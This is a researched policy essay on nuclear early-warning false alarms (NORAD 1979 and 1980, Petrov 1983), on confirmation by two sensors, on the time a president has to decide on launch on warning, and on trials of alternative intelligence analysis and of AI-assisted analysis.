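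Besides replacing the chip, NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added programs to verify that each message left the system as it had entered. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its officers previously had no way of knowing. GAO reports that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, which added a person who could stop a false alarm but could also delay a real one. To keep test data out of the live system, NORAD built a separate test center for $16 million. It had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

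The most important change for human judgment was at SAC. Its duty officer had previously had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. After the change, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD. Officers had improvised this comparison in June, and making it a required step added a short delay in getting the bombers ready.

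In 1980, officers outside NORAD could only partly check an attack warning for themselves. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data straight to all four main command posts, but the other sensors reported only to NORAD. These officers could therefore check a warning of a submarine attack against both the satellites' heat data and radar data. For an intercontinental attack, they received the heat data directly but relied on NORAD for the northern radars' results.

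By 1985 the Air Force was also working to remove another source of disagreement. Bowsher testified that NORAD and the other command posts used different hardware and software and could reach different assessments from the same data. The Air Force had identified this problem in 1980 and had resolved about half the differences. This work was justified because leaders who receive two contradictory assessments in a crisis may lose time or choose the wrong one. But identical software would also repeat any programming error at every command post, and officers would not discover the error by comparing their screens. Bowsher added that false events were still occurring.

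Hart and Goldwater favored another kind of separation, between the people who decide whether an attack is under way and those who respond to it. Some officials wanted to put the whole warning system under one commander, possibly at SAC. The senators agreed that one commander should manage its money and equipment, but recommended keeping the two groups separate. They found no one who disagreed with this separation, but also almost no formal study of the question.

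### Petrov had only the satellites

The best-known Soviet false alarm came from one type of sensor. It happened during a tense period when the United States was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from American territory. Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launch, decided that the alarm was false and told the next command center so (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

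The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a research project on Russia's arsenal, praises Petrov's decision but doubts the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three levels of command above Petrov's would have assessed it. Even if they had all believed it, the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before launching. In response to an alarm alone, its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order later.

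An explosion is a third physical effect, and it is far harder to mistake than heat or a radar echo. Waiting for one makes a false alarm much less dangerous, but a country can risk waiting only if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive. The account of Soviet plans comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since almost no documents on the incidents themselves are available. Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has mentioned a response to "reliable data" on a missile launch, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

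Petrov was still in a difficult position. The satellites' designers were especially proud that computers assessed the data, so he was contradicting the part of the system they trusted most. He also did not know what his superiors would do if he stayed silent.

The Soviet case also shows that requiring confirmation from two sensors means waiting for the slower one. Podvig explains that Soviet satellites could confirm an attack independently but could not give leaders more time to decide, because the country had no radars far enough forward to detect the missiles early.

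### What two sensors cannot confirm

Satellites and radars can agree that a rocket has been launched without showing its purpose. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the area one of the missiles might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected a real missile, but it was unclear where it would land.

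In January 1995 a Black Brant XII, a research rocket launched from Norway, set off an alert in Russia. It was a real rocket with a hot exhaust and a solid body, so better sensors would only have made the Russians more certain that it existed. Norway had announced the launch in advance, in a letter that would have settled the matter, but the letter did not reach the warning crews.

A single rocket can also be alarming because it could carry a nuclear warhead meant to blind a radar, as Postol (2022) explains in slides on Russian early warning. A nuclear explosion high above the radar would emit X-rays that ionize the air at an altitude of 60 to 80 kilometers, and the ionized air would absorb the radar's radio waves. One rocket flying toward Russia might therefore be a scientific experiment or the first shot of a large attack.

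An attacker could also remove the second sensor. Hart and Goldwater expected that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning system early in an attack. The lost sites could then no longer provide the radar confirmation that a strict rule would require, however many launches the satellites detected. Commanders would have to give up the rule or risk treating a real attack as unconfirmed. The loss of a radar might be evidence of an attack, but radars also fail because of power cuts and broken equipment.

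Newer weapons weaken the check without destroying any sensors. A hypersonic glider rides up on a rocket and then flies toward its target through the upper atmosphere, far lower than a ballistic warhead. An object comes over a radar's horizon at a distance of √(2Rh + h²), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the object's altitude. A warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers therefore comes into view about 3,700 kilometers away. A glider at 50 kilometers comes into view about 800 kilometers away, and at 5 kilometers a second it would cover that distance in under three minutes. Satellites would still give early warning by detecting the heat of the rocket that launched it, but radar confirmation would come very late.

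Cruise missiles and bombers are also harder for the satellites to detect. They give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, as Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese early warning. An attack with these weapons might never produce the two confirmations that the rule requires.

### What changes when software merges the evidence

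There is a good case for sensor fusion, which means combining measurements from several sensors into one picture or verdict. Suppose a satellite reports a launch and a radar reports an object, but the object's path does not lead back to the launch point. Two officers who each report "missile detected" would appear to confirm each other, while software that compares the tracks could detect the mismatch and reject the alarm. Fusion can also catch a real missile that leaves only a faint trace on each sensor, and it can keep working if one sensor fails. In principle, it need never do worse than requiring both sensors to agree, because the software could apply that same rule.

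A single combined estimate can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose a fault makes the satellite data look so much like an attack that the software multiplies the odds of one by 10,000, then divides them by 20 because the radar has detected nothing. Together, these invented numbers multiply the odds by 500, which would raise a 1 percent chance of attack to about 83 percent. An officer who sees only the 83 percent has strong evidence of an attack, but wouldn't know what the separate sensor results would show, which is that the radar should have detected the missiles by now and has found nothing.

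The accuracy of the software's answer depends on its assumptions about how the data can go wrong. Engineers can measure how often sunlight causes a false satellite warning and allow for it. They are much less likely to have allowed for a test program's output appearing on the live display or a chip writing random 2s. Officers caught both of these errors by bypassing the computers that produced them.

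China may be the first large test of relying on sensor fusion. Richter and Tom judge that China has the satellites and radars for dual phenomenology but probably does not require it before a nuclear response. Researchers connected with the Chinese military have published several designs, some using AI, that merge sensor data to identify missiles. Chinese analysts hope that AI will distinguish real attacks from false alarms and leave more time to decide. An earlier survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, which worried American military analysts less.

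This evidence is indirect. China's procedures are secret, and engineers who write about detecting missiles have little reason to discuss who must confirm an attack. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot answer the question with high confidence, and that fusion does not by itself rule out a separate check. They would change their view if they found that fused results serve only as advice to the operators, or that separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.

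The American system already merges some data. Under the 2011 instruction, Buckley combined satellite data into event reports, which NORAD then correlated with other warnings. The closer the system comes to producing a single automatic assessment, the less an officer can learn by comparing sources.

A warning center can use a fused picture for speed and accuracy and also give its officers a separate display for each type of sensor, fed by a path that bypasses the fusion software. The extra path costs money, and comparing the displays takes time and trained people. A record of where each piece of data came from, like the one the Defense Innovation Unit wants in its new tool, would help officers trace a doubtful result. But if the same software produces both the result and the record, one fault could corrupt both. In June 1980, NORAD's officers could not see the false messages leaving their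 own building, but officers at SAC could check them because they had another line to the sensors.

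## How much human checking fits into the minutes available?

In November 1979, officers needed only about a minute to notice that the sensor data did not match the attack shown on NORAD's display. Other checks take longer, and the time available for them depends on which options the president wants to keep. A country willing to absorb an attack before responding has no fixed deadline. Under launch on warning, the checks must end early enough for the country's own missiles to get away before the first warheads arrive.

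### The time budget

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives 15 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine stationed closer. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles, became a persistent critic of launch on warning. Hart and Goldwater published no figure for submarine missiles and wrote only that the time "could be short".

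The steps after the president's decision are the easiest to time. Blair estimates that the Pentagon needs a couple of minutes to prepare and send a launch order, that crews need little more than a minute for their checklist, and that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. A 1975 RAND report (cited in National Security Archive 2019) allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. The longer figure may be better for estimating how much time is left for checking, because a missile that has just left its silo is still exposed to nearby nuclear explosions.

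The order takes little time to send because it is short. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), gives the example of a 20-bit order, enough to distinguish more than a million prepared messages. A teletype link of that period, at 300 bits per second, could carry it in under a tenth of a second. An order for a strike that planners had not prepared would need far more data.

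Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that a president would have at most 10 minutes. About two months later, Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations STRATCOM's commander might have 30 seconds to brief the president, who would then have six minutes or less. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, thinks the president would have two or three minutes at best after officers had established that an attack was under way.

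| Step | Time | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes | Official, 1980 |
| Flight of a missile from a nearby submarine | About 15 minutes | Estimate |
| First satellite report | 25 to 30 minutes before an intercontinental missile lands | Estimate |
| Northern radars report | About 15 minutes before it lands | Official, about 1960 |
| Briefing the president | As little as 30 seconds | Estimate |
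| President's decision | From 2 or 3 minutes up to 10 | Estimates |
| Sending the order | A couple of minutes | Estimate |
| Silo missiles leave the ground | Under 5 minutes after the order, including transmission | Estimate |
| Silo missiles reach high altitude | About 7 minutes after the decision | RAND estimate, 1975 |

The table has no row for assessing the attack or holding the conference because they get whatever time is left. Suppose NORAD waits for the northern radars, which report with 15 minutes left. Reserving five to seven minutes for the launch leaves eight to ten for everything else. If the president takes six minutes, everyone who assesses the attack or gives advice must finish in two to four. The conference of November 1979 took almost six minutes to reach its judgment. A conference that long would leave the president two to four minutes, which is close to Lewis's figure.

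A submarine attack also leaves eight to ten minutes before the launch must begin, but that time has to include detection. The missiles could hit Washington and the command posts long before other missiles reached the silos, so the president might feel pressed to decide while still able to give an order.

In an intercontinental attack, however, the satellites report about 10 to 15 minutes before the radars do. Checks people complete during this wait do not reduce the president's time to decide. The wait may be shorter in practice, since Hart and Goldwater expected the northern radars to follow by "several minutes". It nearly disappears in a submarine attack, because the coastal radars detect the missiles soon after the satellites do.

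In 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. His answer did not address how carefully people could carry out these steps in that time.

Fewer people may also join the conference than the procedure provides for. Blair writes that during exercises and real missile launches over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving only the president and the head of STRATCOM.

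### Which checks fit

The form each of the four measures takes depends on the time available. The same is true of alternative analysis, in which analysts build the best case for another explanation. Nobody has published trials of these measures in a warning center, so the placements below are judgments based on the time available.

| Measure | Before any alert | During an alert lasting minutes | With hours or days |
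|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel cell | Staff a second center and give it separate software | It reports its own confidence, if already on watch | It writes a full separate assessment |
| Dissent channel | Write a request for disagreement into the conference script | An officer states a minority view and someone records it | Staff submit written dissents and get replies |
| Re-derivation | Practice working from raw data | Officers compare raw feeds and check a few tracks | Analysts rebuild the judgment from original reports |
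| Staffing floor | Hire, train and schedule enough people | Too late to correct a shortage | Call in more people |
| Alternative analysis | Work out what likely false alarms look like | Too slow, except as a checklist | Analysts argue for rival explanations |

Comparing raw feeds has the best record. Officers did this within a minute in 1979 and within a few minutes in 1980, but only because they already had the second display in front of them and knew what should appear on it. No crew could rework hundreds of tracks by hand. Reworking a sample would still expose a fault like the one in 1979, when none of the supposed missiles appeared in the sensor data, but it could easily miss a few false tracks mixed in with real ones.

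A second center can add its confidence report in one sentence if its crew has followed the event from the start. A team that began work after the alert would spend its first minutes learning what was happening, probably from the people whose judgment it was supposed to check.

An officer can state a minority view even faster, in ten seconds. An attack is far less likely when one of three independent judges dissents than when all three report one. The script should require the chair to ask for dissent, because a junior officer may hesitate to interrupt a call among generals.

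Written dissent and full alternative analysis cannot fit into the minutes available, but analysts can do some of the thinking in advance. They can describe how test data, a decaying rocket body or a faulty communications line would look on the displays, and put the signs of each on a checklist. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists essential under the pressure of a real attack. But they doubted that anyone could write one for every possible event, and asked whether controllers' training struck the right balance between following a list and using judgment. The June 1980 failure supports their doubt, because a checklist was unlikely to include the random 2s that the faulty chip produced.

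### What hours or days allow

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of how long a president would have to make nuclear decisions. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote the resulting paper, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon. They distinguish decisions that a president must make in minutes from those that allow hours or days. A president would have only minutes mainly when an attack threatened to destroy nuclear forces or the means of commanding them, which they consider the least likely but most dangerous case. They think a president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and would then have hours or a few days.

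In that case leaders would want to know not only whether the missiles were real but also what the strike destroyed, why the adversary ordered it and whether more would follow. Separate teams would have time to reach different answers, and those who disagreed could put their reasons in writing.

Strategic warning can provide a similar amount of time before any missile is launched. During the Cold War, American watch teams tracked the routine behavior of Soviet nuclear forces every day, which let them recognize unusual activity. Chambers and colleagues found that this practice had declined. They recommended rebuilding it because even a perfect detection system would add only "seconds or minutes" to a decision about incoming missiles. In their view, the United States should make false alarms less likely before it pays for slightly earlier detection.

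A few hours of notice would also help with the missing advisers, because staff could get them onto secure lines and explain the procedure before anyone had to use it. Most of the people a president would consult have had little exposure to nuclear decisions, according to Chambers and colleagues, who wanted them to take part in exercises every year.

False alarms in strategic warning seem more dangerous than Chambers and colleagues expect. They accept that analysts might read too much into an adversary's movements, but expect little harm because the warning would lead only to planning. However, they also report that warning crews consider the international situation when they judge whether sensor data are accurate. If strategic warning has wrongly raised the estimated chance of attack, crews will find the same sensor alarms much more convincing than in calm times. One mistaken intelligence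 judgment could thus influence every crew at once. This is a good reason to use some of the extra hours to have a second team examine the intelligence separately.

Starting the process earlier also means starting it with weaker evidence. Blair reports that officers now start earlier to relieve the pressure on the president, and that presidents have been notified several times of an ambiguous threat in progress. During the Cold War, even the most serious false alarms did not reach the president.

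### Does AI buy time for deliberation?

Software could shorten several steps in the time budget. Chambers and colleagues thought that a good visual display could help a president understand a crisis sooner, leaving more time for discussion, and the Air Force was already leading work on one. Chinese analysts have similar hopes for AI that sorts real attacks from false alarms. But Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) predicts that warfare with AI will leave less time for human judgment. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan lists faster decision cycles among the main ways AI could affect nuclear operations even without authority over the weapons.

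Software can save only a little time in a missile attack, because it can shorten the processing and discussion of data but cannot slow the missiles. Suppose a crew takes three minutes to assess an event and a program takes ten seconds. If the program replaces the crew's assessment, the president gains nearly three minutes but loses the crew's independent judgment. If the crew still makes its own assessment, the president gains little time. Software saves time without this loss by taking over clerical work such as formatting messages, connecting calls or lining up two sensors' data for an officer to compare.

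Warning satellites nearly doubled the warning time that radars gave of an intercontinental attack. Military planners could have used the extra minutes for deliberation, but the National Security Archive recounts that launch on warning instead became more prominent in policy discussions and in the training of launch crews. Blair recalled practicing it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, as the satellites were coming into service. By 1979, the US nuclear war plan included a version of launch on warning called launch under attack.

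Still, the satellites improved human judgment, because their data helped officers dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980. This is only one case, and many officers already wanted a faster response, but it shows that extra warning time can make a new military option possible and that the option can then use up the extra time.

New weapons could also cancel out the time that software saves. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast maneuvering weapons to reduce warning time. A glider that first appears on radar three minutes from its target would reduce it by more than most software could save.

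Whether the time that software saves goes to human checking depends partly on what commanders write into their procedures. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects come through organizations and their routines more than through any particular model. Before new software enters service, a warning center could reserve the time it saves for a specific check, such as a second center's report. Without such a rule, a commander under pressure would have an obvious reason to act sooner instead.

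Faster answers are useful only if people can tell when the answers are wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin considers AI less risky where it leaves time for human review. He argues that an AI combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, since a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would show in one. This is right if the AI received the same data as NORAD's display. But the sensors' direct feeds showed no attack that day, so an AI connected to them could have found the mismatch, as the officers did.

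AI might save much more time in strategic warning, where the delay comes from having too few people to read all the intelligence. Noticing an unusual movement of forces a day earlier would be worth far more than saving a minute in missile assessment. The extra day would also give analysts time to check the software's conclusion before anyone acted on it.

### Does there have to be a deadline?

The deadline exists because the United States wants to be able to launch its silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Senior officials have objected to this since the 1960s. By one account, McNamara told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. Paul Nitze, a veteran of several administrations, said the idea would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.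 According to a critique from the Carter administration, a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a ...".

In 1979, William Odom, the White House aide who took the early-morning calls about false alarms, advised canceling the launch-under-attack option. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that American silos were under attack. He also pointed out that American missiles launched this way would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty.

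Blair would abolish launch on warning and the silo missiles, and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. Former defense secretary William Perry co-chaired a commission that in 2009 rejected taking missiles off alert but wanted American and Russian presidents to have more time to decide. Perry later called for retiring the silo missiles. Former senator Sam Nunn has also campaigned for years to give leaders more time to decide.

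Defenders reply that having the option to launch on warning makes an attack less attractive. In 1970, Harold Brown, later defense secretary, argued that the possibility of launch on warning would make attacking the silos risky for the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond.

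Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option for similar reasons. They add that if the United States took its missiles off alert, it would want to put them back on alert in a crisis, and an enemy might attack before it finished. Crews who no longer trained for daily readiness might also make more mistakes. If the United States abolished its silo missiles, an attacker would have to destroy only a small number of bases instead of hundreds of targets spread over thousands of square miles, although submarines at sea would remain.

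The two sides differ mainly over how much a president would lose by waiting. The IDA study gives the critics considerable support. It describes the submarines at sea as highly survivable and finds that pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which it calls "extremely unlikely". In most cases, then, a president could wait and still retaliate. This does not refute the deterrence argument, which requires only that Russia cannot be sure the president would wait. But keeping Russia unsure requires keeping a fast launch procedure, which a false alarm could also trigger.

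Chambers and colleagues disagree with Blair about how strongly the procedure pushes a president toward launching. Official policy, which Chambers and colleagues trace across several administrations, is to keep the ability to launch on warning without relying on it. They stress that a president can always decline to act and that recent conference scripts encourage more discussion. Blair counters that crews follow a prepared script and expect a launch order, and that exercises still press the president for a quick decision. He cites General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that commanders never accepted the policy of absorbing the first wave. Both accounts have limits. Blair was campaigning for change. The IDA study by Chambers and colleagues rests largely on unattributed interviews with current and former officials, and they acknowledge that many of their conclusions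 are subjective.

Waiting to see whether an attack lands would greatly change the checker's task. Officers could look for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Union planned to do, and a false alarm would usually end when nothing landed. But after a real attack, it would be hard to keep control of the forces. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that surviving missiles are useless if there is no way left to command them. Landlines and fixed radio stations might be gone, and some of the remaining links would carry data slowly. A president who waited might have more time to think but be able to send only a short, prepared order. This explains why Blair and the IDA study, despite their disagreement, both give high priority to tougher command and communications systems.

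George W. Bush criticized high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama asked the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack. Both still kept the silo missiles ready for prompt launch.

Russia's posture is less certain. Blair believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved, and President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 suggest a similar posture. But Podvig suspects that Russia still plans to wait for explosions before launching. China appears to be developing an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues observed that Russia and China kept most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port during peacetime, and inferred that neither was very worried about a surprise American attack.

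That assessment may be out of date. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and Perry World House describes continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its arsenal. If more countries adopt launch on warning, a false alarm in one could lead it to launch its missiles. Other countries' satellites and radars would then detect a real attack, and their leaders would have the same few minutes to decide.

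## Do parallel analyst cells and required alternative analysis improve judgments?

When strategic warning leaves hours or days, a second team of analysts can study the same intelligence and write its own assessment. US law has required intelligence agencies to seek alternative analysis since 2004. In trials, the best-known technique for alternative analysis has not made analysts more accurate, but averaging the estimates of several people who worked separately has improved accuracy. The history of second teams suggests how useful they are depends heavily on who picks the members and whether anyone has to respond to them.

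### What US law requires

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies, and three short sections cover how the agencies check their own analysis.

Section 1017 requires the director to assign a person or office to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, "as appropriate", of the information and conclusions in their reports. Section 1019 requires a reviewer to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. The reviewer may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any finished report. The reviewer must also survey intelligence staff every year about objectivity. Section 1020 gives analysts in the director's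 office someone to consult about bias or political pressure.

The three sections do not mention structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. Some accounts of the act nevertheless say that it made them compulsory. The words "as appropriate" also let the director decide how much alternative analysis is done.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set more detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially for unlikely events that would have a large impact. A nuclear attack fits that description. Analysts should also list signs that would indicate each alternative is more or less likely. Agencies should tell their readers when they differ significantly with another agency. Each agency must review its own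 reports against these standards, and a later amendment requires yearly training in them.

The directive lets analysts adapt the standards to the time available. The act and the directive both concern written intelligence, so they are much more relevant to strategic warning than to a crew reading out a launch report.

### How the main techniques work

In devil's advocacy, one person or a small group argues against the prevailing judgment. The advocate writes down the judgment and the assumptions behind it, picks the weakest assumptions, looks for gaps or possible deception in the evidence, and presents the best case for a different conclusion, whether or not they believe it.

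A red team, in the narrow sense, takes the adversary's point of view. Its members might ask what a foreign commander would know, fear and want, and then plan that commander's next move. This guards against "mirror imaging", the assumption that foreign leaders will act as one's own would. Congress uses "red team" more broadly, for almost any challenge to an analysis.

Competing teams, often called Team A and Team B, develop different hypotheses. Each gathers the evidence for its position and explains away the evidence against it. The teams then debate in front of colleagues or an outside panel, which looks for the assumptions that divide them. Nobody tells a parallel cell what to conclude, however, so it may end up agreeing with the original team.

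Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure for individuals or groups. Analysts list every hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. They add up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, they check whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings, and list future events that would change it.

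Suppose that in a calm week, satellites report a missile rising from an ocean area where a foreign navy sometimes conducts tests. The table below rates the evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The ratings are invented.

| Evidence | Test launch | Attack | False track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two satellites see the plume from different angles | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nobody announced a launch | −1 | +1 | +1 |
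| There is only one missile | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| The possible impact area includes Alaska | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The missile is still below the radars' horizon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

The radar row does not help separate the hypotheses, so the analysts remove it. Attack then ranks first because it has only one mark against it.

For a calm week, this is almost certainly the wrong answer. The procedure has no step for asking how common tests and attacks are, so the table gives the same ranking in a calm week and in a crisis. Suppose the navy fails to announce one test in ten, and attacks are never announced. Alaska falls in the possible impact area of one test in ten and half of attacks. Every test involves a single missile, but only one attack in five does. If these three facts are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack relative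 to a test by 10 × 5 × 1/5, or 10. If tests from this area are 100,000 times as common as attacks, a test is still 10,000 times as likely as an attack. In a crisis, a test might start out only 20 times as likely, and the same evidence would make it only twice as likely.

The ranking also depends on a single rating. If an analyst rated one missile as highly inconsistent with an attack, all three hypotheses would tie at −2. But another analyst could reasonably object that one missile might be meant to blind a radar.

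The table is more useful for deciding what to look for. It shows that a second launch or a message from the foreign navy would distinguish between the hypotheses better than another satellite's report of the same plume.

### What the trials found

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) examined 63 classified and other internal reports for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organization RAND. Most of the reports showed no sign of the techniques, despite a decade of official encouragement to use them.

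| Reports reviewed | Number | Number using or mentioning a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency reports, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Reports that used a structured technique considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. The others tended to assume that current trends would continue, although the reviewers still judged many of them excellent. The reviewers did not measure whether the reports were right. Analysts may also have chosen structured techniques for topics that lent themselves to several scenarios.

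Artner and colleagues also distinguish between "puzzles", which have a factual answer, and "mysteries", which concern how events will develop. Every report in their sample that used a structured technique dealt mainly with a mystery. Whether a missile attack is under way is a puzzle, so the review offers little evidence about attack assessment. It is more relevant to strategic warning, where analysts try to judge what a foreign leader may do next.

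One of the CIA reports used competing teams to examine a country's political future. The reviewers thought this let each side make its full case and avoided the bland compromise that agencies often reach when they must all agree on a text. But readers could not tell whether the analysts really disagreed or had only taken assigned positions. That would be a serious flaw in a warning report, because only real disagreement is evidence about the threat.

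Earlier experiments had mixed results. In two trials with military analysts, published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. An experiment at the Mitre Corporation found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for existing beliefs, only in people without intelligence experience. Academic studies found that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people reconsider their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their original view, perhaps because listening to someone play a role makes them feel they have tested it.

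Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a stronger test, reported in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two equal groups. One group received half a day of training in the technique and had to use it, while the other could work however it liked. Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Combining all this information under Bayes' rule, and assuming the traits were independent, gave the correct tribe a 46 percent chance.

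| Result | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each trait separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on doubtful ratings | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 64% | 100% of the 16 that the researchers could assess |

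Analysts would have picked the right tribe 25 percent of the time by guessing. The training changed how they worked, and some of the changes were sensible, but it did not noticeably improve their answers. It may have drawn their attention away from the population shares, which the procedure does not use.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted evidence in favor, which uses more of the information. The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it after short training, which is what an agency would get. Participants in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) also seem to have applied the method incorrectly, so people may have similar trouble outside intelligence.

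Defenders of the technique could object that real intelligence rarely comes with precise percentages, and that the analysts averaged only 14 months of experience. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that failed on an easier task should help with real problems, which are harder because sources may be unreliable or deceptive. Their argument is plausible but untested. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

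The researchers separately analyzed the percentage chance that the same 50 analysts gave for each of the four tribes. Each analyst's figures should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 154 percent in the untrained group and 177 percent in the trained one. The trained analysts' figures were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

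Two simple calculations helped much more than the training. The first made each analyst's answers total 100 percent by adding or subtracting the same amount for every tribe. For example, answers of 30, 40, 50 and 40 percent total 160, so subtracting 15 from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. The second calculation averaged the corrected answers of all 50, which cut the error to 9.

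Part of this improvement came only from moderating extreme answers. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, and someone who knew nothing and answered 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points. But the 50-person average did better than that, and larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do. The analysts therefore had some knowledge that averaging brought out. Most of the reduction in error came from the first few people. Adding a second and then a third analyst made a clear difference, but adding a fourth or later analyst brought no significant further gain.

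A warning center could apply this result with little extra work by asking three analysts for separate estimates before they talk. Averaging the estimates would not remove a mistake all three shared, such as believing the same forged document. The decision-maker should still see each estimate as well as the average.

### Trials with AI assistance

AI could make alternative analysis much faster. Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that structured techniques took too long, and a program can list rival explanations in seconds. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that intelligence agencies have adopted.

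The evidence so far supports using AI to find facts more than to weigh conflicting accounts. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to analyze 50 news articles about a 2017 poison-gas attack in Syria. Fourteen, chosen at random, had an AI tool that answered questions, summarized articles and labeled names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored everyone against the answers of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

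The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, mainly on short factual questions. The difference was not significant on questions that needed a longer argument. The soldiers with AI also gave probability estimates closer to the experts', but were no more confident in those estimates.

The AI search gave wrong answers to the two questions that had no positive answer, because it always found some passage that seemed relevant. One asked which other countries had taken part in an American air strike, and none had. Current models may handle such questions better, but this kind of error would be especially harmful in nuclear warning. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized that the reported attacks were false largely because the sensors had detected nothing.

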